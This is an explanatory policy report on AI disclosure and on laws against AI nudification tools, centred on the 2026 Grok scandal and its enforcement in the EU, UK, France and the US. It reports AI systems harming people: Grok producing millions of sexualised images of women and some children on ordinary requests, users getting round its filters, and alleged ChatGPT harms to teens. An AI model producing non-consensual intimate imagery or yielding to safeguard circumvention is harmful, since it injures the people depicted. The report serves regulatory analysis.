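People often lose others' trust by disclosing that they used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which participants judged organisations and people such as professors, managers and designers. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who said nothing. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the effect. This fits the finding by Reif and colleagues that people who use AI at work correctly expect others to think less of them.

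Political consultants may also be reluctant to disclose that they use AI. Researchers writing for Brookings asked consultants for examples of AI in campaigns and received very few. They suspect consultants held back because most voters dislike the technology. In a March 2026 Marist poll that FiftyPlusOne cites, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

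Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Honesty is therefore the better choice for someone who expects to get caught. Let *d* be the trust a person loses by disclosing, *e* the trust lost through exposure and *q* the chance of exposure. Hiding AI use costs less on average when

*q* × *e* < *d*.

If people lose twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing, a person who cares only about trust will hide AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. A student whose teacher has no reliable way to check faces a much lower chance than that. Marks that survive editing would raise the chance of exposure for pictures and video, but by much less for text that people can rewrite.

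A school or employer can also reduce the penalty for disclosing. If every student fills in a form about how they used AI, and "to check my grammar" is an ordinary answer, honest students stand out less. The experiments suggest that compulsory disclosure alone won't remove the penalty. Teachers would also have to stop giving lower marks for uses they have allowed, or students will learn to leave the form blank.

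## What can the law require, and of whom?

Labeling a fake nude as AI-generated does not help the woman it depicts, so legislatures have also banned some uses of AI and some AI tools. If a colleague made the picture, four parties may have been involved: the colleague, the company that supplied the tool, a business that used the tool in its work, and the platform where the picture spread. Prosecutors and regulators have to prove something different against each.

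| Who has the duty | A current law | What the enforcer must prove | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, England and Wales | The user intentionally made or requested an intimate image of a person who had not consented, and did not reasonably believe that she had | Conviction in a magistrates' court |
| Maker of the tool | EU AI Act, Article 5 | The tool makes such images, and the maker either intended this or could have foreseen it and lacked adequate safeguards | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
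| Deployer | EU AI Act, Article 5 | The business used the tool for the purpose of making such images | The same |
| Platform | EU Digital Services Act | One of the largest platforms failed to assess or reduce the risks of its service | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Crimes for the person who makes the picture

In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) notes that some countries have begun to punish the making of such images without requiring proof of the offender's motives. The English offence works this way, so the colleague can't escape conviction by saying that the picture was a joke or that he never showed it to anyone. He is also guilty if he asked someone else to make it, which helps the police when the maker is an anonymous stranger online.

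Other countries differ in which act they punish and how severely.

| Place | What the law punishes | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making a sexual deepfake; possessing, buying or watching one | 7 years; 3 years |
| Florida | Making or requesting one | 5 years |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing one; distributing one | 1 year; 2 years |
| Texas | Making or distributing one | 1 year |
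| Canada | Distributing one | 10 years |
| Ireland | Distributing one with intent to harm, or recklessly | 7 years |
| United States (federal law) | Publishing one or threatening to | 2 years |

Canada has the longest prison sentence in the table, but its offence does not cover someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it to himself. The federal crime in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has the same gap. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher acted knowingly, that the subject had not consented, that the image was not a matter of public concern, and that the publication either caused harm or was meant to.

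People disagree about whether making a fake picture should be a crime if nobody else sees it. One argument against this is that a private fake is like a private fantasy, and the state should not regulate either. But a file can leak, and a woman who finds such a picture on a colleague's phone has reason to be frightened even if he never sent it. If creation is an offence, prosecutors also don't have to prove who shared the picture. When a fake has passed through several group chats, the police may never learn who shared it first, though they may find the app and the original photograph on one person's phone.

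Germany had not yet made sexual deepfakes a crime in themselves when AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* described a draft bill on the subject. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but not creating them.

In December 2025 the British government also announced that it would criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools. It later said it was targeting tools designed to make intimate images without consent. Prosecutors could often prove that purpose from the supplier's own advertising, but it would be much harder to prove for a general photo editor that can also undress people in images when asked. The EU's ban tries to cover both kinds of tool.

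### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Commission did not include this ban in its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Companies had until 2 December to comply.

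The digital rights network EDRi (2026) considers the ban rushed and objects that legislators bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. It also points out that companies may still export systems that the EU prohibits.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two points to Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act. Point (ba) prohibits anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent must cover the new material, so a model who sells nude photographs of herself does not thereby consent to strangers generating more.

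Point (bb) applies the same prohibition to child sexual abuse material. Nobody can consent to such material, and the child need not be real. The ban exempts people with a lawful reason, such as police officers investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

The ban on intimate images covers genitals, buttocks and female breasts only if the picture exposes them, so it does not cover a realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini. In Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok, more than half of the sexualised conversations involved putting someone in a sexualised outfit rather than removing clothes, and most of those pictures would probably be lawful under this rule. The ban also excludes cartoons and edits that brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background.

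Article 5(1a) then limits who can break the ban. A provider breaks it only in one of two situations:

- generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

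A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator to make pictures of shoes does not break the ban, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident.

Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so the ban on use probably doesn't apply to a man who makes a fake nude from his former girlfriend's photograph at home, or to a pupil who makes one of a classmate. Only criminal law can apply to them, and in some member states it doesn't yet cover making the image.

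### Applying the test to different tools

A website that advertises "undress any girl" is the easiest case, because its promotion makes its intended purpose plain. Adding a filter would not make it lawful. Operators may try to stay within the law by requiring users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph agreed. But under the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the law's articles, a system built for intimate images should be able to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent reliably. A tick from the uploader does not show that the woman in the photograph consented. A service that matched her identity document to her face and asked her directly might meet this standard, although few customers of nudification sites would want to use it.

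A general image generator with filters was not built for abuse, so a regulator has to show that abuse was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate. Nobody who trains an image model in 2026 can plausibly claim not to have foreseen requests for nudes. The dispute will therefore mostly be about how good the filters are and whether inspectors can reproduce the abusive output. A single nude after 5,000 oddly worded attempts is weak evidence against the provider, but nudes in 30 of 100 ordinary attempts are strong evidence. Inspectors could run the test with a photograph of a staff member who has agreed to it, because the system cannot detect her consent.

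Many apps run on another company's model, but the app's maker is still the provider of the app and has to show that the app as a whole is safe. When the Tech Transparency Project tested an app that used Grok, the developer said he had not known it could produce a topless picture. That would be a weak defence, because the legal standard is what a provider could reasonably have foreseen. His quick tightening of the settings would count in his favour, because how a provider corrects misuse once it learns of it also matters under the ban.

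Open-weight models are the hardest to classify. The Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to the practices prohibited by Article 5. But Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only a component of a system until someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights can therefore argue that it has not supplied a system. That argument is weaker for someone who packages the same weights in a program with an upload button.

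Even where the ban applies, much depends on the phrase "significant technical modification". If a user can disable the safety checker by deleting one line of code, the developer can hardly call that significant. Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs probably is significant. Low-rank adaptation lies between the two, since making an add-on takes some skill but downloading a finished one takes seconds. The recitals let regulators consider how a system was released when they decide which corrections are reasonable. A developer can't recall copies from people's computers, but it can filter the training data of the next version.

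Volunteers who re-upload add-ons of real women may escape this part of the ban, because the Act defines supply to the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity. An anonymous hobbyist's upload may not count as commercial, although a free product can.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate", and this is the weakest part of the ban. Suppose users try 200,000 times a month to undress someone with a popular image generator, and its filters stop 99.5% of the attempts. The service would still produce 1,000 fake nudes a month. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" such images, which suggests that 1,000 is too many, but the recitals also accept safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, so the service might still comply.

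The recitals list measures such as cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work against known and foreseeable misuse, including simple ways to get round them. A provider must therefore do more as its competitors improve. If the best companies reduced their failure rate to one in 10,000, the filter in the example would be much harder to defend, even if it worked as well as before.

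One argument for leaving the standard open is that a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date, and companies could install everything on it without checking whether it worked. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the ban but wanted it drafted carefully so that it would not catch legitimate uses. The final text excludes medical images and virtual fitting rooms that don't expose intimate parts without consent. Still, a small company needs to know roughly what it has to achieve, and a vague standard favours large companies that can afford lawyers and testers.

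The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies must therefore comply for at least several weeks before they can read the final version. The guidelines would help most if they described a test that specified which kinds of request to try, how many times to try them, what failure rate is too high for a service of a given size, and how quickly a provider must block a reported workaround.

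### How the ban differs from the Act's older prohibitions

The AI Act has prohibited some other practices since February 2025, including manipulation and social scoring. To prove manipulation, a regulator must show that a system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these substantially distorted people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that the decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Social scoring means rating people over time on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a council could not use such a score to deny a family a nursery place because of the family's parking fines.

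The prohibitions on manipulation and social scoring are harder to enforce than the one on nudification. Proving that a chatbot changed someone's decision is difficult because nobody can observe what the person would have decided otherwise. Proving social scoring requires evidence from inside the organisation about how it used the score. With nudification, the regulator can see the fake image and doesn't have to prove that it harmed anyone.

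The older prohibitions are also less specific about general-purpose systems that users turn to a prohibited purpose. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission addressed this by expecting providers to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as feasible and proportionate. It also expected them to forbid the prohibited uses in their terms and give deployers suitable instructions. These guidelines are not binding, as DLA Piper (2025) noted. The nudification ban writes a similar expectation into law, so a provider can now be fined for an ineffective filter even if its acceptable use policy is strict.

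### Fines, and the authorities that would impose them

The maximum fine for breaking any Article 5 prohibition is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As with the labelling rules, Jarovsky explains, small and medium-sized companies face whichever amount is lower. That makes sense for an honest start-up but works badly for nudification sites, which earn a little over $400,000 a year on average, by Indicator's estimate. A small company with a turnover of €400,000 faces a fine of at most €28,000, less than a month's sales, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

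Fines under the AI Act will matter mainly to large companies whose general tools can be misused, which are also the most likely to have decent filters already. Against dedicated nudification sites, regulators will have to rely on their power to demand corrective measures and on the companies that help customers find those sites. The Commission seems to recognise this. On 2 December it sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they assess and limit the spread of nudification apps. It had already used the same law to investigate X over Grok.

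No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 so far, although the power to impose one has existed since August 2025.

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities share supervision. The AI Office has sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including the typical nudification tool, a small app built on another company's model.

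The law gives these authorities considerable powers, including access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. But in April 2026, eight months after the deadline for appointing the authorities, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. Those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaited a final decision. The other five were for Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and the list had none for France or Germany.

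The law firm CMS gives a very different picture in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which reports that all the member states have met their duty to notify the Commission of their authorities. CMS worries about fragmentation, and so many authorities could disagree about what counts as an adequate filter. Neither figure shows how many of the authorities employ someone who can test an image generator. The new regulation calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests that legislators doubted it had them.

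According to the Commission's announcement, victims can complain to the authorities or enforce the bans directly in court, and the ban leaves their existing rights under national privacy law intact.

### Minnesota's ban and the First Amendment

Minnesota passed a similar law, but an appeals court has put it on hold. The law forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person showing an intimate part that was not visible in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A company could face a civil penalty of up to $500,000, and victims could sue for damages. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one House member supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban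 as xAI Appeals* (2026).

xAI sued on 27 July, days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the district court refused to suspend the law on 4 September. The judge, Donovan Frank, held that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation that the balance of equities weighs heavily" in the state's favour. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis suspended the law anyway, in a one-sentence order without reasons.

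Neither court has decided whether the law is constitutional. When a law restricts speech because of its content, US courts generally uphold it only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The interest here is strong. In 2020, Minnesota's supreme court upheld the state's law against sharing real intimate images without consent, and a fake can humiliate its subject in much the same way.

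xAI has a better argument about how much speech the law restricts. The 2020 case concerned people who shared pictures, whereas the new law applies to companies whose tools make them. As MPR News describes it, the ban depends on what the picture shows and not on whether the person agreed, so it may also prevent an adult from making a nude of herself. A court could ask why the state did not simply punish the people who make or share such pictures without consent. Minnesota can answer that this has not worked. It told the court that products like xAI's Grok Imagine generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material, while xAI maintains that the tool has rigorous protections.

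The recitals of the European text address this kind of challenge. They state that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but is proportionate, because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented and requires only reasonable safeguards from general providers. A state that copied those limits would probably have a better chance in an American court than Minnesota has now.

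Laws on political deepfakes are even more vulnerable to free-speech challenges, because political speech has the strongest protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes. One violated the First Amendment, and the other conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law to override them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges. The order exempted state child safety rules from the proposed override, which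 would protect part of a law like Minnesota's but might not protect the part that covers adults.

### Suing a developer over its safety claims

State attorneys general can sue AI companies without a new AI law. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in a state court. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a news report that draws on the newsletter Platformer, summarises the complaints. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

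The Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) explains that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws, which generally forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, a state typically has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. The state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which would be much harder. The First Amendment also gives little protection to a company's false statements about its own product. The same approach has already won $942 million from Meta.

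OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It cited its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. That last point is fair, since eight judgments against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. But the company's claim about its protections is the kind a state will test in court.

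These suits are a flawed way to prevent misuse because a deception claim punishes a company for promising more safety than it delivers. A developer that promises nothing is harder to sue, even if its model will help anyone with any request. The suits may therefore lead companies to make more modest claims as well as better products. Court-ordered safeguards would avoid this problem, but a judge would have to decide what counts as a safe chatbot without a clear definition, just as European regulators lack a clear definition of an adequate filter.

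Politics may also limit the campaign. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is far smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Florida had sued OpenAI separately in June.

### Offenders abroad and evidence in company hands

The EU ban applies to providers anywhere in the world that place a system on the EU market (see the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke, 2026). A regulator in Dublin can therefore fine a company in Belize. Collecting the fine is harder if the company has no office, staff or bank account in the EU, and an operator who hides behind a registration service may not even receive notice of it.

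Police face a similar problem with individual users. The best evidence that the colleague made the fake nude may be in an American AI company's records, and his phone may show nothing if he used a browser and deleted the picture. Since 2022, a treaty has let British police demand data directly from US companies, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Parliament made the English creation offence a minor one that only magistrates' courts can try. That makes cases quicker to try, but the maximum sentence is far below three years, so police still have to request the data through the American authorities, which can take months.

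Delay matters more with AI than with most regulated products. Minnesota could enforce its law for two months before the appeals court stopped it, and the appeal may take many more. In that time a nudification site can change its name, host and underlying model, so the tool at issue may no longer exist when a court rules.

Companies can often act faster than the state because they already hold the evidence. xAI has begun suing users who, it alleges, bypassed Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent. It can match an image to an account without anyone's permission, and a lawsuit under its terms of service does not depend on whether the user's country has criminalised the image. But xAI decides which users to sue, and it has little reason to publicise cases where its safeguards were poor.

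## What did the Grok image scandal of 2026 show about enforcement?

In January 2026, users of X publicly used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised pictures of women and children, and reporters, researchers and regulators could watch it happen. Enforcement should have been unusually easy. Nobody had to trace an anonymous website operator, because Elon Musk's company xAI both made Grok and owned X. It could see the requests, refuse them, delete the pictures and ban the users.

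### From the editing button to the block

According to EUbusiness, X had been building Grok into its platform since 2024. In late December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let users edit any picture on X with one click. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a study by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), dates the surge in the feature's use to 29 December. Interest grew sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Users asked Grok's account to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in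 the previous nine days.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The image editing continued after this post, which came from a chatbot and was not necessarily a company statement.

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, by the newspaper's account, or 9 January, by CCDH's, by limiting image-making to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of pictures. But paying users could still undress people, and the web version of Grok still did so for free, according to a timeline by Futurism. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify, but it also meant X was charging for the feature people were abusing.

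On 14 January X blocked users from editing pictures of real people to undress them. The company said that nobody could now use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

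By 22 January several countries had banned Grok, SpaceDaily reported. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines were among them, and all three later lifted their bans. A government can impose a ban like this quickly because it doesn't have to finish an investigation first, but the ban also cuts off everyone who uses Grok for other purposes.

The problem continued after the January measures. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting round the safeguards were circulating openly (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). xAI removed the links WIRED had found (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026), but the removal left unexplained why a reporter, rather than xAI, had to find them. In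 September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026).

### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

CCDH produced the best-known estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, to be sexualised, which scales up to about three million images, or 190 a minute. The sexualised person appeared to be a child in 101 of the sampled images, which scales up to about 23,000.

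A random sample can by chance contain too many or too few sexualised images. If *N* is the total number of images, *n* the size of the sample and *p* the share judged sexualised, then the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With *p* = 0.65, this comes to about 30,000 images either way, or 1% of the estimate. The figure for children is much less precise, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on only 101 images.

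Classification errors could affect the estimate far more than sampling error. CCDH used an AI tool to recognise sexualised images and reports that it had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of the tool's flags that are right with the share of sexualised images it finds. A tool can get this score by finding every sexualised image but being wrong about nearly 10% of its flags, or by making no false flags but missing nearly 10% of the images. If the tool worked equally well on Grok's pictures, the true total could be from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million, a range ten times as wide as the one due to sampling. CCDH checked the images of children by hand, so classification errors probably affect that estimate less.

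The definition was also broad. CCDH counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as pictures showing sexual poses or fluids. It did not collect the requests or the original photographs, so some of the three million images may show people who do not exist, who asked for the picture themselves, or who were already wearing a bikini in the original. CCDH says it cannot tell how many people consented.

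This partly explains the difference from Fontana and colleagues' figure of about 3% of Grok's image conversations, which covers only sexualised pictures of real people. The two teams may also have sampled different weeks. Anyone who cites either percentage should say what it measures.

The New York Times separately ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised images of women. This is compatible with CCDH's higher figure, because it leaves out men and children and was meant to be conservative. The agreement on the general scale is useful because Musk, who sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X, might reject its work as hostile. A court dismissed that lawsuit,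 though an appeal was pending in January.

It is safest to say that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images of women in nine days, and that nobody knows how many of the women had consented. Even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 pictures. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work to make than a picture, but the forum had years to collect them.

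### What Ofcom could investigate

On 5 January, Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X answered on time, and Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people in Britain will see illegal content, and to update that assessment before making a significant change to their service. Platforms must also take proportionate steps to keep intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material away from users, and remove such material quickly when they learn of it.

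Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. But it must first gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it believes X broke the law, and consider X's reply before making a final decision.

The investigation covers X but not xAI. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act applies mainly to services where users share content with one another, to search services and to pornography. A chatbot that offers none of these falls outside it. Suppose a man asks Grok's account on X to undress a colleague in a photo, and the account posts the result in a public thread. Ofcom can investigate whether X did enough to prevent that. If he makes the same picture in the separate Grok app and keeps it on his phone, Ofcom generally cannot act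 unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the Act requires only an age check. If he then posts the picture on X, X's duties apply again.

The gap is large because xAI put its strictest limits on the part of Grok that Ofcom could investigate and left the app and website more permissive. xAI may have done so for a different reason, since the public pictures on X also caused the most outrage. Other British law covers some of the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation of both X and xAI on 3 February. It is asking whether they used people's personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards, and neither question depends on whether anyone shared the picture. Making an intimate image without consent became a crime on 6 February, about a month after the flood of images.

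Ofcom also announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. This is a sensible way to check a company's account of its safeguards, but Ofcom has not yet reported its conclusions.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to focus on illegal content, including the intimate images that started the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content without deciding whether X had broken them. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still produced sexualised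 pictures when users said the person had not consented. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had made no provisional decision, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

### The risk assessment that X did not make

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) aims to make the largest platforms find such dangers before their users do. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. X reports on these risks every year and must assess any new function likely to have a critical impact on them before releasing it.

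On 26 January, the European Commission opened a case on whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to people's wellbeing (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case also covers whether X sent the Commission a separate assessment before releasing those functions. A useful assessment could have been simple. If two employees had spent an afternoon in December typing "put her in a bikini" under a hundred test photographs, they would almost certainly have discovered the problem.

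The Commission had already ordered X to keep documents about Grok, according to Euronews (2026), and could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) describes a €120 million fine the Commission gave X under the DSA in December 2025, but for the misleading blue checkmark, poor transparency and refusing researchers access to public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct those breaches and gave it six months. The plan does not settle the Grok case, which was still open in early December.

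The European Commission's investigation of X over Grok may stay open for a long time. On 3 December, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional conclusions about scam advertisements, in proceedings that began in April 2024. At the same pace, X would receive provisional conclusions about Grok around September 2028, and would then have the right to reply before any fine.

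Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the DSA was adequate but that the authorities did not adequately enforce it. She finds that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok as a risk. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and its controls "managed". She concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. A risk assessment is worth little if the platform can leave out whatever it likes. She therefore doubts that Europe needed another prohibition, the nudification ban that took effect the day before her article, more than it needed to enforce the DSA.

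Grok had been part of the platform since 2024, and xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, as TechSpot notes, so it would be a poor excuse for X to say that it wrote its reports before the editing button existed. The Commission also seems willing to punish vague assessments, and omitting Grok altogether looks worse than describing it too generally. Sarah K's (2026) article for CCDH, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, describes the Commission's €200 million fine against the shopping platform Temu, whose assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service.

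Vergnolle is right about X, but her argument is weaker for the rest of the market because the risk-assessment duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. They do not help against a small nudification site or, probably, against a picture that someone makes in Grok's own app and never posts. A rule about the tool itself can cover both. Vergnolle also overstates CCDH's figure when she writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is an estimate that could be as low as 19,000, and it includes pictures of children in swimwear, some of which may not meet the legal definition.

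### Prosecutors, states and victims

French prosecutors acted first because they were already investigating X. On 2 January two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, reported the images to the Paris prosecutor's office. The office added the images to that investigation and noted that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

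Unlike Ofcom or the Commission, a criminal court can punish the people who run a company. The prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. In May they handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)). Musk can't prevent this by ignoring the judges too, because they can issue a warrant with the same legal effect. In a book announced in August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the office's cybercrime section, was still calling for him to be placed under formal investigation (Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026)). Any conviction is probably years away.

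Victims have sued in the United States. One case concerns three teenagers in Tennessee. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that abusers turned one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs into illegal sexual images. In another case, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse alleges that Grok generated new illegal images from photographs of her. Musk has denied knowing that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*).

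In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. They allege that it misled consumers about the safety of its products and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. These claims resemble those in the states' suits against OpenAI, but the alleged motive, which no court has tested, is more damaging. If internal messages show that managers expected the abuse and wanted the traffic, the company will struggle to argue that the weak safeguards were an honest mistake.

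The lawsuits could cost the company more than any regulator has so far. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, nearly four times the Commission's 2025 fine.

### X blames its users and objects to censorship

From the beginning, X held users responsible. In early January it said anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". In July xAI filed its first lawsuit against a user (Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026)). After Oregon and Virginia sued, X called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said the people who tried to make it had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". X also said it had acted promptly and the offenders should be prosecuted.

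Users chose to make these pictures, and some committed crimes. But the claim about circumvention does not fit the first two weeks of January, when people typed ordinary requests to a public account and it posted the results. By CCDH's estimate, these included thousands of sexualised images of children. X took at least ten days to impose its first limit and 16 to impose the second.

xAI has also made prosecution harder. According to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which Dupré cites, more than 90% of the company's reports of suspected abuse material lack the information needed to be useful.

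Musk also objected that the British government was looking for an excuse for censorship. American politicians have attacked the DSA on similar grounds, and Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to enforce it less. Ofcom responds that it judges whether platforms' systems are adequate and does not tell them which posts or accounts to remove. British law also doesn't require X to hide anything from people in other countries.

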